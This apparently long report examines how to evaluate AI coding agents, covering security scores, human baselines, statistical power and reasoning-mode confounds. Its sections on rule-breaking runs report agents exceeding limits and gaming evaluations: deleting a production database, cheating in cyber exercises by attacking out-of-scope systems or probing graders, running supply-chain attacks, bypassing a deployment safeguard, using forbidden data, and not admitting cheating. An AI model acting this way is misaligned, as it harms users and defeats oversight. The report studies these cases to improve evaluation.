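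The raw count of findings is most misleading for phi3, a small model from Microsoft. Phi3 has the fewest findings of all twelve configurations because its files declared almost no infrastructure that the scanners could read, and only 5% of them passed a basic format check. In Shaw's statistical model, which adjusts for the number of resources, phi3 has the worst rate of findings in the study, at 4.64 times that of Claude Opus 4.6.

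The study gives good evidence that phi3 can't write infrastructure code, but much weaker evidence that the little it does write is the least secure. On complex tasks, phi3's mean density is slightly lower than Claude Opus 4.6's, while its median is six times as high. Its mean and median are also identical, and almost all of its files declare fewer resources than the smallest human-written ones, so the density may come from a single file. The statistical model uses the logarithm of the resource count, which is undefined for a file with no resources, so the 4.64 depends on how the analysis handled such files.

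The denominator also has to be accurate. Shaw's resource counter works best on Terraform, the most common format in the study, and misses resources in others. It found an average of 0.9 resources in files for CloudFormation, Amazon's format, which raised their density to 18.66, compared with 4.60 for Terraform. For this reason, Shaw warns against comparing formats.

Shaw also caught several faults in the measuring software that had produced plausible numbers without an error message. One read a scanner's findings as zero for ten of the twelve configurations. Another scored missing files as free of vulnerabilities.

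Code can score well on density without working, which is also the weakness of a security rate on its own. Even among the leading models, only 27% to 35% of files passed the format check, so most could not have been used without repairs.

### The human baseline

Files written by people trigger scanner findings too, so a density of four is hard to interpret without a comparison. Shaw scanned 634 human-written files from three public collections with the same tools and found an average of 2.66 findings per resource.

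Density, the number of findings per resource, falls as files get larger. The human files with one resource averaged 4.51, and those with twenty or more averaged 1.10. Without an adjustment for size, some models look safer than people. On complex tasks, for example, the generated files declared about 50 resources on average, against about five in the human files, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a median density of 0.49, about half the human median of 1.00.

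Shaw therefore compared files of similar size and found that every configuration had between 3.21 and 3.87 times the human density. The gap was widest for files with one resource, at 4.9 times, and fell to 1.4 times for files with twenty or more, where it was not statistically significant. The narrow range across configurations is hard to reconcile with a phi3 rate 4.64 times that of Claude Opus 4.6, which is another reason to distrust the 4.64 figure.

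The comparison's main weakness is its prompts. Of the 100 scenarios, 52 asked for an insecure state, such as a server with a public address and an open port for remote login, so a model that followed the instructions got a finding. Another 33 scenarios asked for a protective setting, and only 15 described the function alone. The first version of the paper said that all the prompts described only the function. Lokesh Chauhan, an outside researcher, found the error by checking the published data, and Shaw corrected the paper.

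Without the insecure prompts, every configuration still has 2.40 to 3.87 times the human density under Shaw's classification of the prompts, and 2.48 to 4.21 times under Chauhan's. Only the purely functional prompts can show what models do by default. On those, the density is 4.01 times the human baseline under Shaw's classification but only 2.50 times under Chauhan's, and each figure comes from fewer than 150 files.

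The human files are also an imperfect comparison, because the people who wrote them were not working on the same tasks as the models, and many of the files are teaching examples. The faulty resource counter may also have put some large generated files in the one-resource group, where the reported gap is widest. The scanners probably flag generated files more often than human files of the same size, but "three and a half times" is a rough figure, and the differences between configurations are too small to be a basis for choosing a model.

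Egli and Balebako found that earlier comparisons of human and model code contradict one another. In one, a single person wrote all the human code. Egli and Balebako recommend giving people and models the same exercise in the same environment, and testing whether the code works before checking its security.

### Runs that break the rules

Some of the worst failures don't appear in the code a model writes. Rabanser and colleagues cite a coding assistant from Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions not to. Evaluators have to examine what the model did during the run to catch such failures.

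The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested five models for cheating in cybersecurity exercises. Each model had to find a hidden string in a simulated network and was allowed to hack only within set limits. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) defines cheating as using a shortcut that the rules forbid or that lies outside the scope of the task. Some models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems outside the exercise, or probed the evaluation software for the answer.

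None of the prompts encouraged cheating, but all five models tried it. The Decoder gives the rates:

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% (67 of 475) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less often than others, and AISI suspects that the details of training matter more than capability. The cheating rates count all attempts, including failed ones. They come from tasks that call for hacking, so they may not apply to ordinary programming.

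AISI used another language model to monitor the records of the runs, and describes the rates as lower bounds because the monitor can miss cases. If it misses more cases for one model than for another, the true ranking can differ from the measured one. For example, if the monitor caught 90% of the attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol but only 60% of those by Claude Opus 4.7, the true rates would be 14% and 15%, and Claude would have cheated slightly more often. Uneven detection is quite possible because Claude Opus 4.7 rarely wrote down any reasoning for those actions.

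Asking the models themselves worked poorly. They did not reliably admit to an attempt, and they described it as wrong less than half the time.

### Counting a cheating run

An evaluator also has to decide how to score runs in which the model cheats. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, estimates each model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes half the time. METR's June 2026 estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the cheating runs.

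Suppose that in 100 runs, a model succeeds without cheating in 40, fails without cheating in 40, and reaches the goal by cheating in 20. Its success rate is 40% if the cheating runs count as failures, 50% if the evaluator excludes them, and 60% if they count as successes. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate crosses 50%. If success declines slowly as tasks get longer, a ten-point shift in the success rate can change the time horizon a lot.

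A reliability ranking should count cheating runs as failures, because a user who wanted a bug fixed still has the bug if the code only passes the tests by cheating. A laboratory that wants to know how dangerous a model could be also has reason to look at the higher estimates that come from not counting these runs as failures, since a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Leaving the runs out favours a model that cheats mainly on tasks it can't solve, because its hardest tasks then drop out of the score.

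### Weighing severity

A rate of rule-breaking treats a trivial lapse and a deleted database alike. Rabanser and colleagues include severity in their safety score:

safety = 1 − P(violation) × expected severity

P(violation) is the share of tasks in which the agent breaks at least one rule. Expected severity is the average severity of those tasks, where a minor violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a serious one as 1. If an agent breaks several rules in one task, only the worst violation counts.

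The score weights one serious violation the same as four minor ones, so an agent that commits a minor violation in 8% of tasks and an agent that commits a serious one in 2% both score 0.98. A firm whose database is at stake might consider one serious violation as bad as a thousand minor ones. Readers therefore need the number of violations at each level as well as the score.

Expected severity is misleading on its own because it can fall when an agent's behaviour gets worse. An agent with one serious violation in 100 tasks has an expected severity of 1. If it also commits minor violations in nine other tasks, its expected severity falls to 0.325. The full score correctly drops, from 0.99 to about 0.97.

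The formula also shows why Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability average. If an agent scores 0.80 on the other three dimensions and commits a serious violation in 1% of tasks, its safety score of 0.99 would raise the average to 0.85. They instead treat safety as a hard constraint, so good results on the other dimensions can't offset violations.

On the simulated airline tasks of τ-bench, the newest models broke the rules much less often than older ones. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model.

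### Two tests with opposite results

In September 2026 AISI reported on whether OpenAI's models would attack targets outside the scope of a simulated security test. It looked for supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other programs depend on. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. The article gives no run counts, but if Astra and Sol had the same number of runs, the percentages imply at least 48 each.

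AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block this kind of activity. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that the model proposed its attack after a summary of earlier failed attempts, when the permitted routes may have looked exhausted. AISI also warns that the models may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently as a result. Astra still completed an attack occasionally after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope.

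Astra often asked for permission first, which the other two models never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. A human supervisor might have refused and prevented some of the attacks. The 29.2% figure therefore applies to Astra without effective supervision, and the gap between Astra and Sol could be smaller if a person answered Astra's questions.

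OpenAI's own test put the two models in the opposite order. In a simulation based on tasks from its coding agent, Codex, OpenAI found that Astra received about half as many flags for more severe misbehaviour as Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports 34 flags for Astra and 73 for Sol in 54,218 tasks. Astra's cases included changing a deployment script to bypass a safeguard on a live system. Astra also received more flags than Sol for searching for credentials, despite its lower total.

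Both results can be true, because OpenAI sampled everyday coding work, where serious misbehaviour is rare, while AISI designed a situation to encourage it. OpenAI's test is closer to how a firm would use a model for routine programming, although the company was grading its own product. AISI's test is more relevant to unsupervised security work.

Another AISI evaluation shows why the unit of counting matters. During a cyber exercise, AISI found 19 actions outside the permitted scope in 10 of 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol for two, both in the same run. Mythos 5 therefore broke the limits in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). The remaining 44 runs had none. The overall rate of 8% doesn't describe any of the models well.

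These rates also depend on where the evaluator draws the boundary and how clearly they explain it in the prompt. OpenAI reports that the prompt for this exercise listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems they had to leave alone. AISI had given the agents live internet access so they could download tools. An agent with that access can reach many systems on neither list, and the evaluator has to judge whether using them breaks the rules.

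### How far to trust automated judges

A large test produces more records than people can read, so evaluators often have a language model judge them. Rabanser and colleagues used one to score safety and list this among their study's limitations. AISI checked its monitor against cheating attempts that people had identified, and reviews runs by hand before publishing capability results.

Shaw measured how well an automated judge agreed with three cloud-security practitioners. They assessed a sample of the benchmark's scenarios, not the generated code. Shaw reports the results as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

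kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A score of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. For plausibility and the other graded criteria, Shaw used a version of the score that penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

| | Judge against the experts' consensus | Experts among themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Is the scenario plausible? | 0.795 | 0.391 |
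| Does it contain invented details? | 0.640 | 0.266 |
| Is it relevant to security? | 0.489 | 0.059 |
| Does the architecture make sense? | 0.177 | 0.210 |

(The experts' figures use Fleiss' kappa, a related measure for more than two raters, so the columns are only roughly comparable.)

On invented details, the judge matched the experts' consensus in 94.4% of cases, but kappa was only 0.640. Most scenarios contained no invented details, so a judge that almost always answered "no" would also have agreed with the experts in most cases. The kappa formula implies that chance agreement was about 84%. The sample may also have been small, since the judge's exact agreement of 94.4% on this criterion and 27.8% on architecture would fit 17 and 5 out of 18 scenarios. With so few scenarios, one different answer would change kappa noticeably.

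Shaw concludes that automated judges are usable for checking facts but not for assessing architecture. A deeper problem is that the experts agreed with one another barely more often than chance on whether a scenario posed a meaningful security decision, so a judge that matches their consensus on that question meets a standard they hardly share.

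## How many tasks and runs a comparison needs

A model's benchmark score would change if someone repeated the runs, and would change again if the benchmark contained different tasks. To decide whether one configuration is better than another, an evaluator has to estimate how large both changes are likely to be, then use enough tasks and runs to distinguish a real difference from this variation.

### Two sources of error

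Suppose a benchmark has N tasks and an evaluator runs a configuration K times on each. On task i, each run succeeds with an unknown probability p_i, and the score is the share of all runs that succeed. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks as a random sample from a much larger pool of similar tasks. The score can then differ from the true pass rate on that pool because of chance in both the runs and the choice of tasks.

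A single run on task i has a variance of p_i(1 − p_i), and averaging K independent runs divides this by K. The choice of tasks adds Var(p_i), the variance of the success probabilities across the pool, because some tasks are easier than others. Averaging over N tasks divides both parts by N:

variance of the score = Var(p_i)/N + E[p_i(1 − p_i)]/(NK)

E is the average over tasks. The first term is the task-sampling error, and the second is the run-to-run variation. The square root of their sum is the standard error. About 95% of the time, the score lies within two standard errors of the true pass rate.

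More runs per task reduce run-to-run variation but not task-sampling error, which falls only with more tasks. In Miller's example, the tasks' success probabilities p_i are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so Var(p_i) is 1/12 and the average of p_i(1 − p_i) is 1/6. Running each task twice instead of once cuts the total variance by a third, running it six times cuts it by five ninths, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

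With a fixed number of runs, an evaluator learns the most about the whole pool of tasks by running as many different tasks as possible once each. But most benchmarks have a limited number of tasks, and measures of consistency such as pass^5 need repeated runs of the same task.

Task-sampling error doesn't matter if the claim is only about the tasks in the benchmark. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of a driving test with a published list of questions. A firm can likewise ignore this error when it checks whether a new version of its agent still passes the firm's own fixed test suite. Someone who reads a leaderboard to find out how a model will handle other code has to count both task-sampling error and variation between runs.

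### Why five runs of 100 tasks are not 500 tests

In Zhou and colleagues' LeetCode test, GPT-4.1 had a pass rate of 59.6% with the detailed prompt, over five runs of each of 100 problems. Its average variance, which estimates E[p_i(1 − p_i)], was 0.0436 as printed, or 0.0545 with the missing correction.

A single run on a randomly chosen problem has a total variance of 0.596 × 0.404, or 0.241. Subtracting 0.0545 leaves about 0.186 for Var(p_i), so the variance of the score is

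0.186/100 + 0.0545/500 = 0.00186 + 0.00011 = 0.00197

The standard error is therefore about 4.4 points, or 4.5 using the printed 0.0436 without the correction. Treating the 500 runs as independent would give √(0.241/500), or 2.2 points, and an interval half as wide as it should be. Miller warns against pooling runs this way, because five answers to one problem are little evidence of how the model would do on other problems.

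Almost all of the error comes from the choice of problems. With one run per problem, the standard error would have been 4.9 points, so using five runs lowered it by only half a point. For a claim about these 100 problems alone, the standard error would be √(0.0545/500), or 1.0 point.

Tasks can also resemble one another. Miller looked at a reading benchmark with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, where a model that misunderstands a passage is likely to get several questions wrong. Accounting for this tripled the standard error. Similarly, all SWE-bench tasks come from 12 projects, and a model that knows one project well may do well on all of that project's tasks. Error bars that treat the tasks as independent may therefore be too narrow, and 12 projects are too few to measure the effect precisely.

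### How much scores move between full runs

Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of their twelve configurations ten times on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The gap between a configuration's best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. DeepSWE-preview, an open model tuned for coding agents, scored from 28.8% to 32.4% with the same scaffold and settings, so a group that ran it only once could have published any score in that range.

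The standard deviation of the ten scores was between 0.7 and 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. This measures only run-to-run variation, because every full run used the same 500 tasks. With a different scaffold, DeepSWE-preview had a pass rate of 34.4% and a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The variance formula implies a task-sampling error of about 1.5 points as well, which more runs would not change.

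Six of the twelve configurations used temperature zero, and their scores still varied. The standard deviation was higher than at the models' usual temperatures in four cases and about the same in two. A standard deviation estimated from ten runs is uncertain by about a quarter, so the increases could be due to chance.

A small difference early in a run can change its outcome. On one Django task, two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature zero produced the same first 93 tokens. One run then searched a single file for the relevant code, while the other searched the whole directory. The run that searched one file later put its new code in the wrong place and failed, and the other solved the task.

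Lowering the temperature can also change what an evaluation measures. DeepSWE-preview fell from 31.4% to 20.4% when the team set its temperature to zero. Miller advises against using temperature to reduce noise, because a task that the model solved 60% of the time may become one that it always solves or always fails. This turns run-to-run variance into task-sampling variance, which more runs can't reduce. In one of his examples, the task-sampling variance triples.

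### Calculating the number of runs

Statistical power is the probability that an experiment will detect a difference of a given size if it exists. If an evaluator makes n full runs of each of two systems, and the score of each run has a standard deviation of σ, the difference between their average scores has a standard error of σ√(2/n).

The usual test calls a difference significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which happens by chance 5% of the time when the systems are equally good. For the observed difference to pass this threshold 80% of the time, the true gap d has to be a further 0.84 standard errors above it:

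d = (1.96 + 0.84) × σ√(2/n)

n = 2 × 2.8² × σ²/d² ≈ 15.7σ²/d²

With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point gap takes 9 full runs of each system, and detecting a 1-point gap takes 36. Bjarnason and colleagues give the same numbers. Halving the gap quadruples the number of runs required. On SWE-bench Verified, running each of two systems 36 times takes 36,000 task attempts in total.

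The formula treats σ as known, but a team usually has to estimate it. If a team's ten runs have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, σ could plausibly be between 1.0 and 2.7 points, and detecting a 2-point gap could take between 5 and 30 full runs. Jarmak cites a recommendation of at least 20 pilot runs, which would narrow the range for σ to between 1.1 and 2.2 points.

The evaluator also has to choose d in advance. Jarmak suggests using the smallest gap that would change a decision, such as whether to pay for a more expensive model. Calculating power afterwards from the observed gap is circular, because a small gap will always produce a low power estimate.

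Too few runs can also exaggerate the differences that reach significance. With one full run of each system and a standard deviation of 1.5 points, an observed gap must be at least 4.2 points to be significant. A true lead of 2 points will therefore be significant only if the observed gap is, by chance, more than twice as large.

### Paired comparisons

When two configurations attempt the same tasks, the evaluator can subtract their results task by task before calculating the error. If their success probabilities on task i are a_i and b_i, then

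variance of the gap = Var(a_i − b_i)/N + (E[a_i(1 − a_i)] + E[b_i(1 − b_i)])/(NK)

The same tasks tend to be hard for different models, so the difference a_i − b_i usually varies much less across tasks than either probability does. Pairing therefore reduces the task-sampling error. It doesn't reduce run-to-run variation, but the evaluator can do that by averaging more runs.

Wang estimated the smallest significant gap between two typical models on HumanEval, which has 164 problems, when both solve about half of them:

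| | One run per problem | Many runs averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 11 points | 8 points |
| Paired | 8 points | 2 to 4 points |

Pairing single runs works about as well here as averaging many unpaired runs, and it needs no extra runs at all.

Wang found that across many benchmarks, with one run per task, the standard error of the paired gap between two models is usually close to the standard error of one model's score. For two models that solve about 80% of SWE-bench Verified, the gap's standard error would be about √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or 1.8 points. A gap of 3.5 points would then be significant, while an unpaired comparison would need 5.0 points. With single runs, the true lead would still have to be about 5 points for an 80% chance of detecting it. Wang's figures don't adjust for related tasks, so the real thresholds may be higher.

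The power calculation in the previous section assumed a fixed set of 500 tasks, so it ignored the first term, the error from sampling tasks. Suppose A leads B by 2 points on average, and the lead varies across tasks with a standard deviation of 20 points. The task-sampling error of the gap is then 20/√500, or 0.9 points. With nine full runs of each model, run-to-run variation adds 0.7 points, for a combined standard error of 1.1. Nine runs are enough to detect a 2-point lead on these tasks, but when the result is generalized to similar tasks, that lead is less than two standard errors.

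When each side of a comparison has one pass or fail per task, evaluators can use McNemar's test, which counts only the tasks where the two results differ. Zhou and colleagues used it to compare two prompts by the number of problems each model solved in all five runs. Leaving aside o4-mini, the largest change was 4 problems out of 100, with a p-value of 0.219. That p-value fits a split of five problems favouring one prompt and one favouring the other. In the exact version of the test, a gap of five problems or fewer is never significant, because even a five-to-zero split isn't. The researchers put their chance of detecting a 4-point change at less than 20%, so their failure to find a prompt effect is only weak evidence that there is none.

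Pairing works only if both configurations face the same task. Jarmak describes an experiment in which one system received a modified copy of the code and the other received the original, so the comparison wasn't paired even though the task names matched. Readers can pair two published percentages only if the evaluators also release their results for each task.

### One task, hundreds of runs

In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) repeated a single task hundreds of times. They gave coding agents a working program that predicts which US flights will leave at least 15 minutes late. Each agent could edit the program and try up to 40 experiments to improve its predictions. The program trained on 100,000 flights from 2005, and the agent could check its progress on 100,000 labelled flights from 2006. The final score came from a million other 2006 flights that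 the agent never saw.

The score, called AUC, is the probability that the program ranks a randomly chosen late flight above a randomly chosen punctual one. Random guessing would score 0.5, and the original program scored 0.7148.

After a preliminary round of three runs per configuration, the researchers chose three scaffolds (pi, OpenCode and Hermes) and combined each with two models, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek 4.1 Flash. They ran each of the six configurations 52 times with the same data, prompt, computing budget and type of machine. They then ran each scaffold another 52 times with a larger model, GLM-5.3.

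The average scores of the six original configurations ranged from 0.7361 to 0.7456, a spread of 0.0095. Scores from individual runs of a typical configuration had a standard deviation of 0.0107, larger than the whole spread. In a comparison of two scaffolds on the same model with three runs each, the weaker scaffold would have come out ahead between 28% and 44% of the time.

The researchers used a rounded version of the power formula, 16σ²/d², which gives 39 runs of each scaffold to detect the widest gap on GLM-5.3 and 113 to detect the widest gap on GLM-5.3 Flash. At the list prices in the study, these comparisons would cost about $750 and $115. Narrower gaps need far more runs. Detecting the 0.0021 difference between OpenCode and Hermes on GLM-5.3 Flash would take nearly 400 runs of each. Even 39 and 113 runs may be too few, because the researchers picked the widest gaps after seeing the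 results, and such gaps are likely to be partly luck.

Changing the model had a clearer effect. GLM-5.3 scored 0.0091 higher on average than the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash, a difference of about seven standard errors. Detecting a gap of that size takes about 21 runs of each model. With only one run of each, Flash would have scored higher 28% of the time.

Ten of the 312 runs in the main experiment broke the rules about data, and the seven highest scores all came from these ten. Five trained their program on the labelled 2006 flights, which the rules reserved for checking progress. The other five made each prediction depend on the other flights in the batch. No run had access to the hidden flights, so some of the improvement may have been real, but it came from data or methods the rules forbade.

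Excluding the runs that broke the rules lowers the best score from 0.8293 to 0.7695 but hardly changes the spread between averages. It also reverses the order of two configurations on GLM-5.3 Flash, where Hermes leads OpenCode by 0.0010 if every run counts but trails it by 0.0021 if only the compliant runs do. Neither gap is large enough to support a ranking. However, someone who kept the highest-scoring program would almost certainly have kept one that broke the rules.

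A user who wants one good program needs far fewer runs than someone who wants a ranking. Picking the best compliant result out of three attempts raised the typical score by 0.0081, nearly as much as switching to the larger model did.

The researchers then tested the delivered programs on a million flights from 2007:

| Compliant runs only | 2006 flights | 2007 flights |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain over the original program | 0.0280 | 0.0092 |
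| Spread between the six configurations | 0.0095 | 0.0021 |
| Typical standard deviation between runs | 0.0107 | 0.0060 |
| Advantage of the larger model | 0.0091 | 0.0027 |

Only a third of the gain remained, and 33 of the 446 compliant programs did worse than the original. The differences between configurations shrank proportionally more than the noise did, so they take more runs to detect. By the same formula, detecting the widest gap among the six would take about 20 runs of each configuration on the 2006 flights and about 130 on the 2007 flights.

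The study measures run-to-run variation very well, but on only one task. So its 52 runs per configuration can't show which configuration is better at other kinds of programming, or how many runs a benchmark with hundreds of tasks would need.

### Rare failures

A safety test often ends with no failures at all, and the evaluator then has to work out what failure rate is still possible. If a configuration fails in a share r of its runs, the probability that n independent runs are all clean is (1 − r)^n. The highest rate compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

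(1 − r)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − r) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small r, ln(1 − r) is close to −r, so r is about 3/n.

With GLM-5.3 Flash, pi broke no data rules in 52 runs, while Hermes broke them in 5 of 52. The difference isn't quite significant (p = 0.057 in Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts), and pi's true rate could still be as high as 5.8%. Ruling out a failure rate of 1% takes about 300 runs without a failure, and ruling out 0.1% takes about 3,000. To have an 80% chance of telling a 1% rate from a 2% rate, a comparison needs about 2,300 runs of each configuration.

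These numbers assume independent runs. Six clean runs on each of 500 tasks add up to 3,000 runs, but the failure might occur only on an unusual kind of task that the benchmark lacks. In that case the repeats add almost nothing, and the bound is closer to 3/500, or 0.6% of tasks. The bound also covers only failures that the evaluator's checks can detect. Calculating it requires the number of runs, so the report that GPT-5.5 never completed a supply-chain attack in AISI's simulation is hard to interpret without that number.

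### Intervals for small samples

The usual 95% confidence interval for a success rate s after n runs is s ± 1.96√(s(1 − s)/n). This formula is unreliable when s is near 0 or 1. For example, after 52 runs with no failures, it gives a failure rate of exactly zero with no uncertainty.

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, as well as Zhou and colleagues, use the Wilson interval instead. With 1.96 rounded to 2, it is

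[s + 2/n ± 2√(s(1 − s)/n + 1/n²)] / (1 + 4/n)

For pi's 52 clean runs, this gives a violation rate between 0 and 7%, and for Hermes's five violations, it gives 4% to 21%. The upper end for pi is higher than the 5.8% above because a two-sided interval leaves only 2.5% on each side.

The formula also requires independent observations, so with repeated runs, n should be the number of tasks. This is easy for pass^5, where each task either passes or fails. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 43 of the 100 LeetCode problems in all five runs (interval 34% to 53%), and Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 36 (27% to 46%). Claude's apparent advantage in consistency could therefore be due to the choice of problems, although a paired test might show whether it is.

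For an average of only a few full runs, a multiplier of 1.96 makes the interval too narrow because the standard deviation is also an estimate. With three full runs, the multiplier should be 4.3. If their standard deviation is 1.5 points, the interval is the average plus or minus 3.7 points, which accounts only for run-to-run variation.

Some evaluators use the bootstrap, which estimates the error by repeatedly drawing new samples from the observed results. It works poorly when there are few results. Jarmak cites reinforcement learning experiments in which a bootstrap test with fewer than ten runs found false differences about 10% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

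### Cheaper comparisons

Developers who adjust an agent every day can't do dozens of full runs for each change. *DeltaSelect* (Conn, 2026) presents a way to choose a small set of tasks for comparing two versions of the same agent. The method relies on published results from DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 long programming tasks (not the similarly named model). These results cover 50 combinations of model and reasoning effort, with four runs per task.

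For each task, Conn randomly picked one of each combination's four runs and measured how strongly the results correlated with the combinations' scores on the full benchmark. He repeated this 10,000 times and ranked the tasks by a pessimistic estimate of the correlation, the value that 95% of the repetitions exceeded. Only 22 of the 113 tasks reached 0.5 by this measure, and the median task reached 0.32.

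DeltaSelect takes tasks from the top of this ranking until the budget runs out, skipping any that cost too much. It gives partial credit for the share of fail-to-pass tests that a patch passes. With pass-or-fail scoring, only 11 tasks would have reached 0.5. A formula then converts each task's result to the scale of the full benchmark. The set of tasks stays fixed while the developer changes the agent.

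In Conn's main example, Claude Opus 5 at medium effort leads Gemini 3.6 Flash at high effort by 20.3 points on the full benchmark. He calculates that running each model once on nine tasks would be enough to show a significant difference and would cost $113, compared with $3,064 for the published runs of both models. Part of the saving comes from using one run instead of four, since a single run of nearly all the tasks would cost $741.

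The $113 estimate is also optimistic. The projected p-value is 0.047, so the expected result only just passes the threshold, and an actual test would miss it about half the time. A 20-point gap is unusually easy to detect. The number of runs needed rises with the inverse square of the gap, so a 2-point gap would take about a hundred times as much data and cost more than the published runs. Conn chose the tasks using the same results he then tested them on, which probably makes the method look better than it is, and he didn't check whether it beats a random choice of tasks at the same cost.

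Conn also used eight of the tasks to revise his own agent's instructions over 13 evaluations, which cost $27.86 in total. The final version cost 58% less to run than the initial one and was cheaper on all eight tasks, a result with a p-value of 0.008. Its score rose from 36.5% to 42.4%, but the standard error was 5.9 points, so the increase could easily be chance. A true improvement would have to be about 16 points for such a test to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

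A small fixed set has other risks. After many rounds of changes, an agent may become good at those eight tasks in particular, and one faulty task can distort the whole result. Conn therefore recommends DeltaSelect for choosing between versions during development, not for ranking models or assessing their safety.

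## Comparing reasoning modes

Buyers who can turn a model's reasoning on or off, or change its effort level, want to know whether more reasoning makes its code more reliable. Turning reasoning on usually changes other parts of the configuration too. These changes are confounds, because any of them could explain a difference in the results.

### What else changes with the setting

The temperature often differs between reasoning modes. Shaw ran Claude Opus 4.6 at a temperature of 0.2 without extended thinking (Anthropic's reasoning mode) and at 1.0 with it, because Anthropic's interface required 1.0 when thinking was on. With newer models, evaluators may be unable to choose the temperature in either mode. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on the quality of generated code, reports that Anthropic's models from Claude Opus 4.7 onward reject any temperature but the default. In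 its guide to GPT-6, OpenAI tells developers to leave the temperature out unless reasoning effort is set to "none".

Reasoning tokens also count toward the output limit, the maximum number of tokens a model may produce in one response. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* warns that a model can hit this limit while still reasoning, so the user pays for the tokens but receives no answer. A benchmark would normally count the task as failed. OpenAI suggests initially reserving at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output.

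Evaluators therefore tend to raise the token limit for reasoning models, which creates another difference between the runs being compared. *Décalage* (Mahmud, Tasnim and colleagues, 2026) allowed 8,192 tokens for a small model tuned for reasoning and 1,536 for the three other small models it tested. *CT0* (2026), which tests models on cybersecurity exercises, allowed 65,536 tokens with reasoning on and about 32,000 with it off.

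Reasoning takes time and money as well. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), Claude Opus 5 built the core of a business-management system at several effort levels. It took 204 seconds and cost $1.00 at low effort, and took 1,070 seconds and cost $4.37 at "xhigh" effort. Both versions got full marks, but the second would have failed under a ten-minute time limit.

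Higher effort may also lead an agent to take more turns. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) found this on SWE-bench Verified. On τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark, it found that the number of turns hardly changed and the models wrote more tokens in each one.

Some comparisons of reasoning modes also change the model. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 come from the same company, and only R1 is marketed as a reasoning model, but they are separate models with different training.

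### Four comparisons that are easy to confuse

Studies of "reasoning" make at least four different comparisons:

1. A model trained for reasoning against a different model. The result may help someone choose between the two, but it can't show how much of the difference comes from reasoning.
2. One model with reasoning on and off. The network is the same, although the temperature and the output limit may differ.
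3. One model at several effort levels. This tests whether a higher setting helps a model that already reasons.
4. One model with and without an instruction to "think step by step", known as chain-of-thought prompting. Only the prompt changes, and the model writes any reasoning as part of its ordinary output.

A higher reasoning setting doesn't always produce more reasoning. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026) ran Claude Opus 5 with budgets of 32,000 and 4,000 reasoning tokens per request. The model used a median of 17,800 tokens in total to write its initial programs with the larger budget, and 18,600 with the smaller one. The budget caps each request, and the model typically used about 400 tokens per turn, far below either cap. The paper therefore treats the two settings as repeated samples of one configuration, and comparing their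 success rates can't show whether more reasoning helps.

### Claude Opus 4.6 in three versions

Shaw's study of cloud infrastructure files includes two of these comparisons on a single model. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote one file per task in each of three versions: standard, with a prompt to reason step by step, and with extended thinking. GPT-5 also appears twice, once at high effort. The figures below are changes in vulnerability density, the number of scanner findings per declared resource:

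| | Simple tasks | Complex tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Standard to extended thinking | −13.2% (p = 0.012) | −14.2% (p = 0.176) |
| Prompted reasoning to extended thinking | −12.0% (p = 0.0013) | −16.9% (p = 0.209) |
| Standard to prompted reasoning | −1.3% (p = 0.238) | −4.8% (p = 0.751) |
| GPT-5 to GPT-5 at high effort | −10.2% (p = 0.153) | +2.0% (p = 0.701) |

Shaw concludes that extended thinking gives a real but modest improvement and that prompting gives none.

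The main reason for doubt is that the model reasoned so little. With extended thinking, it used a median of 29 reasoning tokens on simple tasks, about a sentence or two, and 151 on complex tasks. Shaw puts this at under 1% of the output, which is right for complex tasks, but it is about 3% for simple tasks, where the median output was 886 tokens. Half of the simple tasks used more than 29 reasoning tokens, so the improvement could come from those. Checking whether density fell most on the tasks where the model reasoned most would help test this.

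Temperature is another possible explanation. The standard version ran at 0.2 and the extended thinking version at 1.0, so the 13.2% is the combined effect of extended thinking and a higher temperature. Running both at 1.0 would have left reasoning as the only intended difference, although Shaw describes the temperature gap as a confound that nobody can remove without switching extended thinking off.

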